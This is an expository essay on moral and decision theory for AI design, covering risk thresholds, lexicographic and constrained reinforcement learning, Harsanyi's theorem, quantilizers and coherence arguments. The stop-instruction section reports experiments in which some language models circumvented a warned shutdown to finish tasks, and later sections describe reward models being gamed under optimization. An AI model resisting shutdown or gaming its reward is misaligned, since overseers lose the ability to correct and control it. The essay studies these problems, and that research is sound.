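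Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, used this kind of uncertainty against absolute prohibitions. In their example, a skier is about to cause several deaths, possibly on purpose, and shooting him is the only way to prevent them. Huemer extends the problem to every view that includes lexical priority. An absolutist who tolerates no risk has to forbid almost everything, while one who applies the ban only to certain violations will almost never apply it. The remaining option is a threshold in between. For example, no benefit could justify an act with more than a 1% chance of killing an innocent person, but large benefits could justify smaller risks.

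Suppose two acts each carry an independent 0.8% risk of killing someone, and each would do a great deal of good. Both risks are below the limit, so each act is permissible whether or not the agent does the other. But the chance that at least one of them kills someone is 1 − 0.992², or about 1.6%, which is above the limit, so doing both is forbidden. Huemer thinks this violates the plausible principle that if it is right to do A whether or not you do B, and right to do B whether or not you do A, then it is right to do both. The phrase "whether or not" excludes cases like that of a bomb technician who can safely cut either of two wires but will set off the bomb if she cuts both.

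The problem is reversed for lexically superior goods. A donor has $20,000 and could either help the poor or support two struggling artists, who need $10,000 each. Each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is just below the threshold at which masterpieces take priority. The donor should therefore refuse each artist considered alone but support both together, because their combined chance is above the threshold.

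### Repairing the limit

An absolutist could apply the limit to everything an agent does, so that the second 0.8% risk becomes impermissible once she has taken the first. Huemer objects that no court system could meet this standard. Suppose the limit is 1%, and courts convict only when the chance that the defendant is innocent is below one in 100,000. That is far stricter than any real court. After about a thousand convictions, the chance of having punished an innocent person would still exceed 1%, and the courts would have to stop. If each juror has a separate limit instead, a juror who convicted someone on weaker evidence last year needs stronger evidence this year than the juror next to her.

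The limit could instead apply to each person's risk of having their rights violated. This allows courts to continue, since each defendant's risk is small. Huemer tests a limit of 10% on the case of a soldier who can end a just war in one of two ways. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or he can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Under this rule he must destroy a city, because shooting the man exceeds the limit, while each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk of only 10%.

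Forbidding only intentional harm doesn't help either, even though people usually know their own intentions. Someone may intend to kill a particular person without knowing whether he is innocent, so we still need to know what chance of innocence is low enough to permit the killing.

Another repair is to ignore very small risks. Lee-Stronach (*Morality Under Risk*, 2018) argues that nearly all absolutist theories can imply plausible verdicts about risk, and that critics assume the wrong formal structure for them. He keeps most of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms but lets absolutists violate continuity. According to Martin Smith, Lee-Stronach also leaves improbable outcomes out of the calculation. If the driver may ignore a one-in-ten-million chance of a fatal crash, the first entries tie, and he can go and get the painkillers.

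Smith adopts the same idea but shows that its verdicts depend on how we describe the outcomes. Suppose that ten of ten million identical pills are poisoned and the rest cure headaches, and that we may ignore risks below one in five million. The chance of handing a friend a poisoned pill is one in a million, which we may not ignore. But if we count each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a chance of only one in ten million, so we may ignore all ten and hand over a pill. If we also count each harmless pill separately, we may ignore every outcome. Lee-Stronach avoids this last problem by comparing each outcome's probability with that of the most likely outcome, but the verdicts still change when we divide the outcomes differently.

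Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, raises the same objection and adds that people who ignore small risks become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. The doctor with the three medicines would have this problem if all three risks were below the limit.

Smith's own answer is to judge whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be. If a sober driver in a well-maintained car killed someone on a short trip, we would look for an explanation, such as a brake failure. If someone picked a pill at random and it happened to be poisoned, there would be nothing to explain, and this is true of each poisoned pill in the pile. So dividing up the risk from the pile can't make it negligible, and neither can making the pile larger. Handing over a pill would be wrong even if only one in a trillion were poisoned, while the drive would be permissible with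 a one in ten million chance of killing someone, although that risk is far higher.

### Can trivial goods have a ceiling?

Lazar and Lee-Stronach argue in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) that absolutists can answer their critics with orthodox expected utility theory. This is surprising because orthodox theory includes continuity. One way to reconcile absolutism with continuity is to cap the total value of trivial goods. In *Absolutism and its Limits*, Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn reject the view that lives are infinitely more important than minor ailments, and say that limiting how much minor ailments can matter in total seems more promising.

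Suppose a death counts for 1,000,000, and n headaches together count for n/(n + 10), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Then no number of headaches can outweigh a certain death. But a one-in-ten-million risk of a death counts for only 0.1, and ten headaches count for 0.5, so a drive that carries this risk is worth taking if it cures ten headaches. These preferences satisfy all four axioms, and they explain why someone might refuse to trade a life for any number of headaches and still drive to the pharmacy.

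However, the ceiling makes the benefit of curing our ten people depend on how many others have headaches. If another 90 people across town have them too, the total is 100/110, or about 0.91, and curing our ten lowers it only to 0.90. The benefit is less than 0.01, so the drive is no longer worth the risk, although the ten people feel just as bad as before. We could avoid this by counting only the headaches that a single decision affects, but then the verdict depends on whether we treat two trips to the pharmacy as one decision or two, as it did with Huemer's two acts.

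Huemer would give up lexical priority instead. On his view, if an act that is certain to break a rule has a reason of weight W against it, then an act with probability p of breaking the rule has a reason of weight p × W against it. W can be enormous, so the view can still hold that rights give way only in extreme circumstances. He sees no evidence that favors absolutism over this view. A very large finite W would explain even the most obvious candidate, people's refusal to trade a life for any number of headaches, in every case anyone is likely to face.

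### Three ways to build a priority into a machine

In reinforcement learning, an infinite penalty causes the same trouble it caused the doctor. Standard methods estimate the average total reward that follows each action. If every action carries some chance of the infinite penalty, every average is minus infinity, and the system can't learn which actions are better.

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the reward finite and adds a limit on something else, such as the probability of an accident. Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route worth 10 units, with a two-in-a-million chance of killing a pedestrian, or a slow route worth 4 units, with no such risk. If the limit is a one-in-a-million chance of a death, the robot's best policy is to toss a coin between the routes, which yields 7 units on average and exactly meets the limit.

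The budget implicitly puts a value on a life, though it seems to avoid doing so. A robot with no budget and a penalty of 3 million per death would rate the two routes equally, since 10 − 0.000002 × 3,000,000 = 4. If the fast route were worth 64, the same budget would imply a penalty of 30 million. The implied value of a life therefore varies with what the robot has to deliver. Designers must also decide whether the budget covers one trip, one day or the robot's lifetime, which raises Huemer's problem about combined risks again.

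Lexicographic reinforcement learning ranks the rewards instead. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Joar Skalse and colleagues, the system starts with all possible policies and keeps those whose first reward is within some margin of the best achievable. Among these, it keeps the ones that come close to the best on the second reward, and so on down the list. With a margin of zero, the system acts on lexicographic utilities, and speed matters only in choosing between equally safe policies. Speed matters more often as the margin grows.

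Unlike a budget, the margin depends on what is achievable. If even the safest route carried a risk of three in a million, no policy would fit the one-in-a-million budget, but the lexicographic method would still yield a choice. The drawback is that a new option can change the choice between old ones. Suppose a robot must choose between a fast route with a risk of six in a million and a medium one with a risk of one in a million, and the margin is five in a million. Both are close enough to the safest, so it takes the fast one. If a very slow route with no risk opens, the fast route falls outside the margin and the robot switches to the medium one. No fixed ranking of the routes would produce both choices. The same problem arises for the moral theory that accepts any act with at least 80% of the best available well-being.

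Thresholded lexicographic ordering, the subject of *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), uses a fixed standard instead of a margin. Every policy that meets the standard on the higher-priority objective counts as equally good on it, so a new, safer route doesn't rule out an old one. But the designer has to set the standard, which brings back the arbitrary limit.

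| Method | How it treats a risk of death | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Finite penalty | Trades it for reward at a fixed rate | A large enough reward justifies any risk |
| Infinite penalty | Scores every risky act at minus infinity | Can't tell a large risk from a tiny one |
| Risk budget | Allows it up to a limit | Depends on the period covered, and sometimes no policy qualifies |
| Lexicographic, no margin | Minimizes it before considering anything else | Other goals almost never count |
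| Lexicographic, with a margin | Allows policies close to the safest | Adding an option can change the choice between the others |

### The case for an absolute stop instruction

It is hard to be sure that an action won't kill someone, but an instruction to shut down is much clearer. Benavoli and colleagues argue that a useful robot can reliably obey such an instruction only if obedience has lexical priority over its tasks. They cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who warned language models that they would be shut down when they began their next task. Some models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes got around the shutdown to finish their work. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt normally takes precedence.

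Benavoli and colleagues want a robot to meet three conditions. It never blocks a shutdown when told to shut down. It never causes a shutdown when told to carry on. The value of obeying doesn't depend on the task, and the value of the task doesn't depend on the instruction. If the robot has finitely many possible acts and its preferences form a consistent ranking, the third condition implies that its utility is the sum of a part for the shutdown and a part for the task. The first two conditions then hold only if the shutdown part changes with the human's instruction, because a robot that always valued staying on would block shutdowns and one that always valued being off would cause them.

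We could give the robot a bonus for following an instruction. If each task is worth between 0 and 10 units, a bonus of 25 is enough to make it abandon one or two tasks. But if it could finish three tasks worth 10 each by ignoring the instruction, it would gain 30 units and lose only 25. For k tasks, the bonus has to exceed 10k, and nobody knows in advance how large k will be. An infinite bonus would always be large enough, but it would make all tasks equally good for a robot that obeyed, since infinity plus 10 equals infinity plus 0. We can avoid both problems by scoring each outcome with a list that compares obedience first and task value second. Obeying while doing a task worth 10 scores ⟨1, 10⟩, which beats both obeying while doing nothing, ⟨1, 0⟩, and disobeying to earn a million units, ⟨0, 1,000,000⟩.

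They recommend building this structure in and learning only the value of the tasks from people's choices. If the training data left out the human's instructions, the robot would learn whichever preference was more common, to be shut down or to stay on, and apply it everywhere.

The argument for a list depends on comparing a single bonus with an unlimited total of task rewards. If the robot lost 11 units for every task it completed after being told to stop, it would never gain by disobeying, however many tasks there were. A finite bonus would also work if the total value of the tasks were limited. So the argument shows that one fixed finite bonus isn't enough, but other kinds of finite utility could still work.

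They also assume that the robot knows what the instruction is, and that humans make mistakes only about tasks, never about the shutdown. Suppose the robot is 99.9999% sure that nobody has told it to stop. Checking its messages again would make it slightly surer, and under lexical priority a slightly higher chance of obeying outweighs any amount of work, so it might go on checking forever. A designer could tell it to treat an empty inbox as conclusive, but this is a rule for ignoring small risks, like the one that let the driver go to the pharmacy.

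Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a robot with a strict ban on killing might refuse to drive out for a coffee. They think the stop instruction is more manageable because its consequences are easier to prepare for, as when a pilot takes over from an airplane's autopilot. They think lexical constraints are much harder to apply to vaguer rules, but not impossible with similar safeguards. They leave open how to implement lexicographic utilities in a real system.

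### Would such an agent lose money?

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* defends each of the axioms, including continuity, by arguing that agents who violate them can be exploited. But an agent with lexicographic utilities can't be exploited with certainty. Such an agent ranks all lotteries in a single transitive order, so if it accepts only trades that move it up the order, it can't end up with something it ranks below what it started with.

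The most an exploiter can arrange is an almost certain loss. Suppose the agent holds a ticket that pays 1,000 units but carries a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a death. It would pay 10 units to get rid of the ticket. In all but one case in a billion, this leaves it 1,010 units worse off than keeping the ticket, and we can make the chance of a death as small as we like. Someone who already accepts continuity will find this foolish. The agent would answer that it gave up 1,010 units to remove a chance of killing someone, and that it would have given up more.

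## The moral case against an agent that maximizes

An agent with lexicographic utilities still always takes the option it ranks highest. Even if someone wrote human values down as a utility function, with every exchange rate and priority correct, we might not want an agent that maximizes it. Many moral philosophers think such an agent would wrong people, and some safety researchers worry that any function we write will contain mistakes, which maximizing makes worse.

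### Expected utility theory and utilitarianism

An expected utility maximizer may care only about itself, whereas utilitarianism concerns everyone's good. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves divides textbook utilitarianism into three claims: well-being consists in pleasure, the best outcome has the largest sum of well-being, and we ought to bring about the best outcome. Expected utility theory implies none of them.

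People still confuse maximizing a utility function with utilitarianism because both involve maximizing a number. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that a reinforcement learning agent is like a utilitarian who judges each act by the pleasure it brings, with reward in place of pleasure. But a program that learns chess from a reward for winning gives no weight to anyone's happiness. It would become utilitarian only if its designers made its reward the sum of everyone's well-being.

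### Harsanyi's theorem

The classical utilitarians gave almost no argument for adding up well-being. In 1955, John Harsanyi derived a sum from three premises, which philosophers now usually state in terms of what is good for people:

- For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for her satisfies the four axioms.
- The moral ranking of prospects, by how good they are overall, satisfies the axioms too.
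- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the ex ante Pareto principle, where "ex ante" means before anyone knows how the chances turn out.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof by comparing two gambles, which we can adapt to two tenants in damp flats. For both, staying put has a utility of 0 and a house with a garden has a utility of 1. The small dry flat has a utility of 0.8 for one tenant, Ann, and 0.5 for the other, Bob. A housing officer could toss a coin in two ways:

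- **Together:** heads, both get small flats; tails, both stay put.
- **Apart:** heads, only Ann gets a small flat; tails, only Bob does.

Each tenant has a 50% chance of a small flat under either toss, so by the Pareto principle the tosses are equally good overall. Let the moral value be 0 if both stay put and 1 if both get houses. Together is worth half the value of moving both tenants. Apart is worth half the value of moving only Ann plus half the value of moving only Bob. Since the tosses are equally good, the value of moving both tenants is the sum of the values of moving each one alone.

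Moving only Ann doesn't affect Bob, so the moral ranking has to follow what is good for her. A small flat for her is as good as an 80% chance of a house for her. If giving her alone a house has a moral value of w, giving her alone the small flat is worth 0.8w. If giving Bob alone a house is worth v, giving him alone the small flat is worth 0.5v, and moving both is worth 0.8w + 0.5v.

The premises don't determine the weights w and v. To treat Ann and Bob equally, we need a further principle of impartiality, on which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. The Pareto principle is also open to dispute. The tenants are always equally well housed under Together, whereas one is always worse housed than the other under Apart. Greaves notes that people who think equality matters in itself have a principled reason to reject the Pareto principle.

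### What the sum adds up

Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark objected instead that, even if the premises are true, the numbers in the sum need not measure well-being. Ann's 0.8 means that the small flat is as good for her as a particular gamble, not that it gives her 80% of the well-being she would gain from the house.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this by supposing that a person's utility is the square root of her well-being. If two people each have a well-being of 5, their utilities add up to about 4.47. If one has 10 and the other 0, the utilities add up to about 3.16. Total well-being is 10 in both cases, but the sum of utilities is higher when the two people are equally well off. Ranking outcomes this way is prioritarian, meaning that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and it satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) quote Sen's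 complaint that the theorem "asserts a good deal less than classical utilitarianism does".

The theorem connects risk with inequality. If a 50% chance of 10 units of well-being is exactly as good for someone as 5 units for certain, utility is proportional to well-being and the theorem yields utilitarianism. If the 5 units for certain are better for her, the theorem yields some form of prioritarianism.

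Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that Sen and Weymark assume a quantity that was never well defined. A box "twice the size" of another could be twice the height or twice the volume. Similarly, she thinks, "twice the gain in well-being" had no single meaning before decision theory, and Harsanyi reasonably gave it one. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark accepts that Broome and Mathias Risse had found a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but still rejects their proposal on normative grounds.

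The difference can matter in practice to an AI developer. Surveys that ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10 give a measure of well-being that doesn't come from gambles. Adding up those ratings is a different policy from adding up utilities, whatever we call them.

The blog post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI that acts on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. It concludes that designers should probably leave any extra term, such as one for equality, out of the AI's utility function. But the theorem allows them to give priority to the worse off. It does rule out a preference for Together over Apart, though a designer can keep that preference by giving up the Pareto principle.

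### Objections to always choosing the best

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that utilitarianism doesn't take seriously the distinction between persons. It makes sense for one person to put up with painful dental treatment now for comfort later, because she is the one who benefits. Utilitarians reason the same way about a whole society, although the people who bear the burdens may get none of the benefits. Nozick used the same point to support side constraints, since the person we sacrifice for others has only one life.

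Harsanyi's other well-known argument invites this objection. He asks what a rational, sympathetic observer would choose if she had an equal chance of being anyone. Suppose one policy gives 999 people a well-being of 10 and one person 0, and another gives all thousand people 9. She chooses the first, because its average is 9.99 rather than 9. She would still choose it if she averaged the square roots of well-being, which gives about 3.16 for the first policy and 3 for the second. Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be, but he thought they would pick the arrangement in which the worst-off person does best, which here is the second policy.

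An agent that agrees with Rawls can still maximize expected utility by scoring each outcome according to its worst-off person. But it has to give up the Pareto principle. If a fair lottery decided which of the thousand people got 0 while the rest got 10, each person would have an average prospect of 9.99, which is better for all of them than a certain 9. The agent would still choose the certain 9, because the lottery always leaves someone with 0. Rawls's objection therefore counts against adding up well-being, not against using a utility function.

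A requirement to do what is best also leaves little room for choice. Suppose a woman could give a kidney to a stranger or keep it. If one option is better, she acts wrongly by choosing the other. Most people think that she may do either and that giving the kidney would be admirable. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory, meaning good beyond what duty requires. Counting her own interests more heavily may make keeping the kidney the best option, but then giving it away becomes wrong.

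An AI system may have little of its own to give up, so the objection matters mainly for the advice it gives. An assistant that treats the best option as required would count a user's quiet evening at home as a mistake whenever she could have spent it volunteering.

Bernard Williams made a more personal objection in 1973. In his example, a laboratory offers George, an unemployed chemist, a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job and work faster. His family also needs the money, so utilitarianism implies that he should accept. Williams thought this attacked George's integrity, because utilitarianism would require him to set aside the convictions his life is built on whenever other people's plans changed which choice had the best outcome.

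This objection applies less easily to machines. Many people would be relieved if an AI system had no life projects to defend, but they might still want it to have firm commitments. A law firm could hardly use an assistant that would disclose a client's secret whenever doing so had slightly higher utility.

### A standard and a method

Utilitarians often reply that maximizing is a standard for judging acts, and that agents needn't use it to decide what to do. A doctor who keeps every patient's secrets may do more good over her career than one who calculates the consequences each time.

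Roff thinks this split fails. If the doctor sees that telling one secret would do more good, she must either tell it, and so return to calculating, or keep it even though that is wrong by her own standard. Critics call the second response rule worship. The problem arises for an agent that itself applies the standard. Designers could use the standard to choose rules for a system that never applies it, and that system would not face the conflict.

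The reply therefore helps with keeping secrets, and perhaps with integrity, but it doesn't answer Rawls, who objects to the standard itself. If it is unjust to give one person nothing so that 999 others can have slightly more, it is still unjust when the designers do the calculation.

### Process, participation and character

In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas (2022) blames an "optimizing mindset" among computer scientists and economists for reducing ethics to predicting and fulfilling preferences. His main target is Russell. Tasioulas argues that if enough Romans enjoy watching lions eat a few Christians, adding up preferences could favor the show. Russell uses "preferences" broadly enough to include other people's horror at it, but the Christians' lives would still depend on how many people are horrified and how strongly.

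Tasioulas also thinks we care about how decisions are made. A cancer patient may want only the most accurate diagnosis, whether it comes from a doctor or a machine. But a defendant sentenced by a robot judge loses something even if the sentence is less biased, because the judge isn't a fellow citizen whom others can hold to account. A defender could include "a human judge passed the sentence" in the outcome, as with the bystander's killing. This would give the right verdict, but someone would first have to notice that the process matters.

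Participation is harder to include in a utility function. Tasioulas holds that a good life consists in successfully engaging in worthwhile activities, so a government couldn't provide one by putting a happiness drug in the water. Citizens also value taking part in political decisions because it affirms their status as free and equal. A machine could assign a utility to their participation, but if it then worked out how much of a say they should have, it would be making one of the decisions they wanted to make themselves.

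Tasioulas applies his pluralism to efforts to reduce unwanted variation between judges. When two judges make different bail decisions in similar cases, both may have found acceptable ways to balance the risk of reoffending, the gravity of the charge and the effect on the accused's children. An algorithm that removed this variation wouldn't necessarily be correcting mistakes. He grants that treating like cases alike also matters, but sees no guarantee of a single best balance.

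Virtue ethics offers a different ideal, an agent with traits such as honesty and courage. In *Moral machines*, Wallach and Vallor (2020) argue that utility functions, goals and preferences have no ethical significance in themselves. They hold that we can be assured that human-level or superintelligent systems are safe only if those systems embody something like moral character. In *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, Ober and Tasioulas (2024) consider Aristotle's approach the most compelling framework for AI.

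Some developers already use character training, which encourages traits such as curiosity and honesty in a language model. Laukkonen and colleagues see it as one possible way to train virtues, and criticize safety work for aiming only at systems that are "not unsafe". Their abstract combines "cultivating virtues" with "maximizing human flourishing", although they warn against treating well-being as a single objective. An honest assistant wouldn't weigh whether to lie each time, so virtue answers the law firm's worry more clearly than maximizing does. Virtue is less helpful when honesty and kindness conflict, and developers would still need a way to tell a virtue from a convincing imitation.

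### Is good enough good enough?

An agent could also rank options by how good they are without insisting on the best. Herbert Simon called this satisficing, and the philosopher Michael Slote defended it as a moral view in the 1980s. In one of Slote's examples, a hotel manager offers a free cabin to a stranded family with no money. He goes down his list until he finds one that suits them, without looking for the best.

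A maximizer can approve of this, because checking every cabin takes time. Suppose instead that the manager is holding the keys to a good cabin and a better one, both free and equally close. If he knowingly gives the family the worse one, we would expect him to have a reason, and "it was good enough" is a weak one. This is a strong objection to satisficing when the agent knows which option is better, but an AI system often knows only which option scores higher on an imperfect measure.

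### Maximizing a flawed measure

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how Gao, Schulman and Hilton found this effect in reward models in 2023. They optimized against an imperfect reward model and scored the results with a stronger one. Past some point, further optimization lowered the stronger model's scores. This happened both with reinforcement learning and when they generated many answers and kept the one the imperfect model scored highest.

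Whether the effect occurs depends on where the extreme scores come from. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimization remains useful if true quality varies more extremely than the errors in the measure. If the errors are more extreme, the highest-scoring options are mostly those with the largest errors, and optimization becomes useless and then harmful.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a stronger result for very capable agents. Unless the measure contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal, a capable enough maximizer will cause a catastrophe and would do better to ignore the measure. But however little information designers provide, some measure would improve on present performance if the agent's capabilities were limited enough. The proof shows that such a measure exists, but not that designers would find it.

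### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent that optimizes only up to a point. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human would be likely to take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks one at random from, say, the top 10%.

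We can try this on an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), in which a model gives one of three answers to a question. One of them, the trick answer, is rare and poor but has a feature that the scoring system wrongly rewards.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
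| Trick | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

A maximizer always gives the trick answer, which has a quality of 0.4, while the original model's answers average 0.74. A quantilizer samples from the top 50%, which consists of the trick answer (2%) and good answers (48%), so its average quality is (0.02 × 0.4 + 0.48 × 0.9) / 0.5 = 0.88.

| Share it samples from | Chance of the trick answer | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
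| 100% (the original model) | 2% | 0.74 |
| Top 50% | 4% | 0.88 |
| Top 10% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Top 5% | 40% | 0.70 |
| Top 2% | 100% | 0.40 |

A quantilizer that uses the top 10% never makes an action more than ten times as likely as it is in ordinary behavior, so its average hidden harm is at most ten times that of ordinary behavior. Taylor proved that no other method achieves more expected utility under the same worst-case limit, if all we know is that ordinary behavior does little harm on average. This also answers the demand for a reason to take an option with a lower score, since the agent can't tell whether a top score reflects quality or error.

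The guarantee may not be enough, because ten times a small risk of disaster may still be too much. It also applies to each decision separately, so over ten decisions an agent that uses the top 50% could make a particular sequence of actions 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as likely as under ordinary behavior. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The post *when to use quantilization* adds that the guarantee assumes hidden effects are only harmful. If ordinary behavior sometimes has huge hidden benefits, a quantilizer could lose them, and only imitating ordinary behavior is sure to do no worse.

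Methods that limit optimization are generally vulnerable to errors in the measure that lie close to ordinary behavior. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares methods on small artificial problems, starting from a true reward of 0.31. With one flawed measure, unrestricted optimization raised the true reward to about 0.67 and then lowered it to 0.40, while a method with bounded adjustments ended at 0.60. With another measure, whose errors lay close to the starting behavior, the bounded method scored 0.87 on the measure, but the true reward fell to about 0.04.

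### Putting the limit inside the function

A defender of maximizing could propose writing moderation into the utility function by capping it, but a cap doesn't limit how hard the agent tries to reach it. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 for making at least a hundred paperclips and 0 otherwise. It gains nothing extra from making a million, but it does gain from raising its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%, so it may keep counting the paperclips, making spares and guarding the factory.

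Another way is to subtract a penalty for straying from ordinary behavior. RLHF commonly does this with KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that the penalty can fail if the errors in the score are extreme enough. Suppose the original model gives some answer once in a trillion times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 10 million. A new model that gives this answer once in a million times gains about 10 points on average. It otherwise behaves as before, so the penalty is tiny and the model is no better. A quantilizer that used the top 10% could give the answer at most once in a hundred billion times, for an average gain of 0.0001.

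The quantilizer's random choice can't come from a utility function over outcomes. A lottery's expected utility never exceeds the utility of its best possible outcome, so a maximizer never needs to choose at random. The post on when to use quantilization notes that even an agent with a penalty for unusual actions tends to settle on one action, and if that action causes the hidden harm, the loss has no limit.

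A maximizer could avoid the trick answer if its utility function accounted for possible errors in the score, but that would require knowing how likely each error is and how bad it would be. A quantilizer needs only a set of ordinary actions that are safe enough on average. Such a set may be easier to supply for answering questions than for tasks no human has performed.

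## The argument that agents without a utility function can be exploited

An agent that doesn't maximize, such as a quantilizer, might be safer than one that does. Some alignment researchers doubt that a very capable system would keep from maximizing, because an agent whose choices fit no utility function will sometimes give up things it values and get nothing in return. Steve Omohundro made this argument about self-improving AI in 2007 and 2008. The best-known version is *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an introduction Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment.

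### Three trades and three cents

Suppose a woman prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She has a slice of mushroom. A trader offers her pineapple for her slice and a cent, and she accepts. She then accepts onion for the pineapple and a cent, and finally mushroom for the onion and a cent. After three trades that she was glad to make, she has the slice she started with and three cents less.

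If she had refused every offer, she would have had the same slice and kept her money. Her strategy was therefore dominated, meaning that another available strategy was better in some respect she cares about and worse in none. Any consistent ranking of the toppings would have protected her, so the argument gives her no reason to prefer a particular one. Cyclic preferences can also cause losses without a trader. In Omohundro's example, someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose wastes a lot of time on taxi rides.

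Few people have preferences this strange, so Yudkowsky's hospital example is more persuasive. An administrator has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible. Suppose he pays $1,000,000 for a transplant that saves one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people. He could have bought the machine instead, saved two more people and had $900,000 left. Unless he accepts every option below some price per life and refuses every option above it, he could save more lives with the same money. This assumes that each option is small compared with the budget. He may find it offensive to put a price on a life. In an experiment published in 2000, most people got angry at an administrator for even considering whether to spend money on a child's transplant or on other hospital needs.

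The reasoning still works if he values some lives more than others. Suppose one department gives up saving eight old people to save two children, while two other departments each give up saving a child to save two old people. Overall, the hospital saves the same number of children but four fewer old people. Value pluralists have to take this seriously, because refusing to set exchange rates doesn't prevent this kind of waste. The council that put a mixed plan on each of ten plots likewise ended up with less housing and less green space than it could have had. But the argument applies only where goods add up across decisions, and it doesn't determine which exchange rates are right.

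### Dutch books

Inconsistent beliefs can also lead to sure losses. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Someone who thinks a coin is 60% likely to land heads and 70% likely to land tails would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads and 70 cents for one that pays $1 on tails. She would spend $1.30 and get back $1 however the coin lands, losing 30 cents.

A less obvious mistake involves conditional probability. The chance that a traveler's train is late and she misses her connection should equal the chance that it is late times the chance that she misses her connection if it is. Suppose she will buy or sell these tickets at the following prices:

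- 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the train is late.
- 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if she misses her connection, with a refund if the train is on time.
- 20 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the train is late and she misses her connection.

The last price should be 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 cents. A bookmaker sells her the two expensive tickets and buys the cheap one from her.

| What happens | She pays | She receives | Her loss |
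|---|---|---|---|
| Train on time | $0.60 | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Train late, connection made | $1.30 | $1.20 | $0.10 |
| Train late, connection missed | $2.30 | $2.20 | $0.10 |

Yudkowsky admits that it is unwise to buy and sell bets at the same price in real life, because the person on the other side may know more than you. He treats the bets as shorthand for a longer argument that assumes only that people prefer more of what they want. He calls his demonstrations, which include a money pump against people with Allais's preferences, "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist" rather than proofs. His confidence in expected utility comes from the number of theorems he thinks support it, and he knows of no rival with comparable support.

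### From losses to a forecast

To get from these examples to a prediction about AI, we need three premises:

1. Any agent whose preferences violate one of the four axioms would accept some series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss.
2. Advanced AI systems will not be open to such losses.
3. Any agent that satisfies the axioms chooses as if it maximized expected utility.

It follows that advanced AI systems will choose as if they maximized expected utility, even if they don't contain an explicit utility function or calculate with one.

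The last premise is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, so the dispute is about the other two. Three main arguments support the claim that AI systems will avoid sure losses. Developers train systems to perform well, and wasting resources hurts performance. Companies also compete, so they keep and improve the more capable systems and drop the rest. Finally, a system that can modify itself has a reason to remove its own flaws, as Omohundro predicted.

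Yudkowsky's version of the argument is more cautious. He accepts that no system can compute perfectly coherent choices in complicated problems. But he thinks an AI that wastes resources only in ways too subtle for people to notice will still look like an expected utility maximizer to them.

### What the theorems prove

Alignment researchers have often cited theorems for the claim that every violation leads to a sure loss. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of them states this.

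| Result | What it assumes | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences among lotteries satisfy the four axioms | The agent chooses as if maximizing expected utility |
| Savage | Preferences among acts satisfy his axioms | The same, with probabilities derived from the preferences |
| Jeffrey–Bolker | Preferences among propositions satisfy their axioms | The agent can be represented in a similar way |
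| Cox | Degrees of belief satisfy certain conditions | The beliefs have the structure of probabilities |
| Dutch book | The agent bets as its beliefs recommend | It is open to a sure loss exactly when its beliefs break the rules of probability |
| Complete class (Abraham Wald) | Preferences are complete and transitive | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities |

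Only the Dutch book and complete class results concern losses. Dutch book arguments constrain beliefs, not preferences, so the woman with the pizza could have coherent probabilities.

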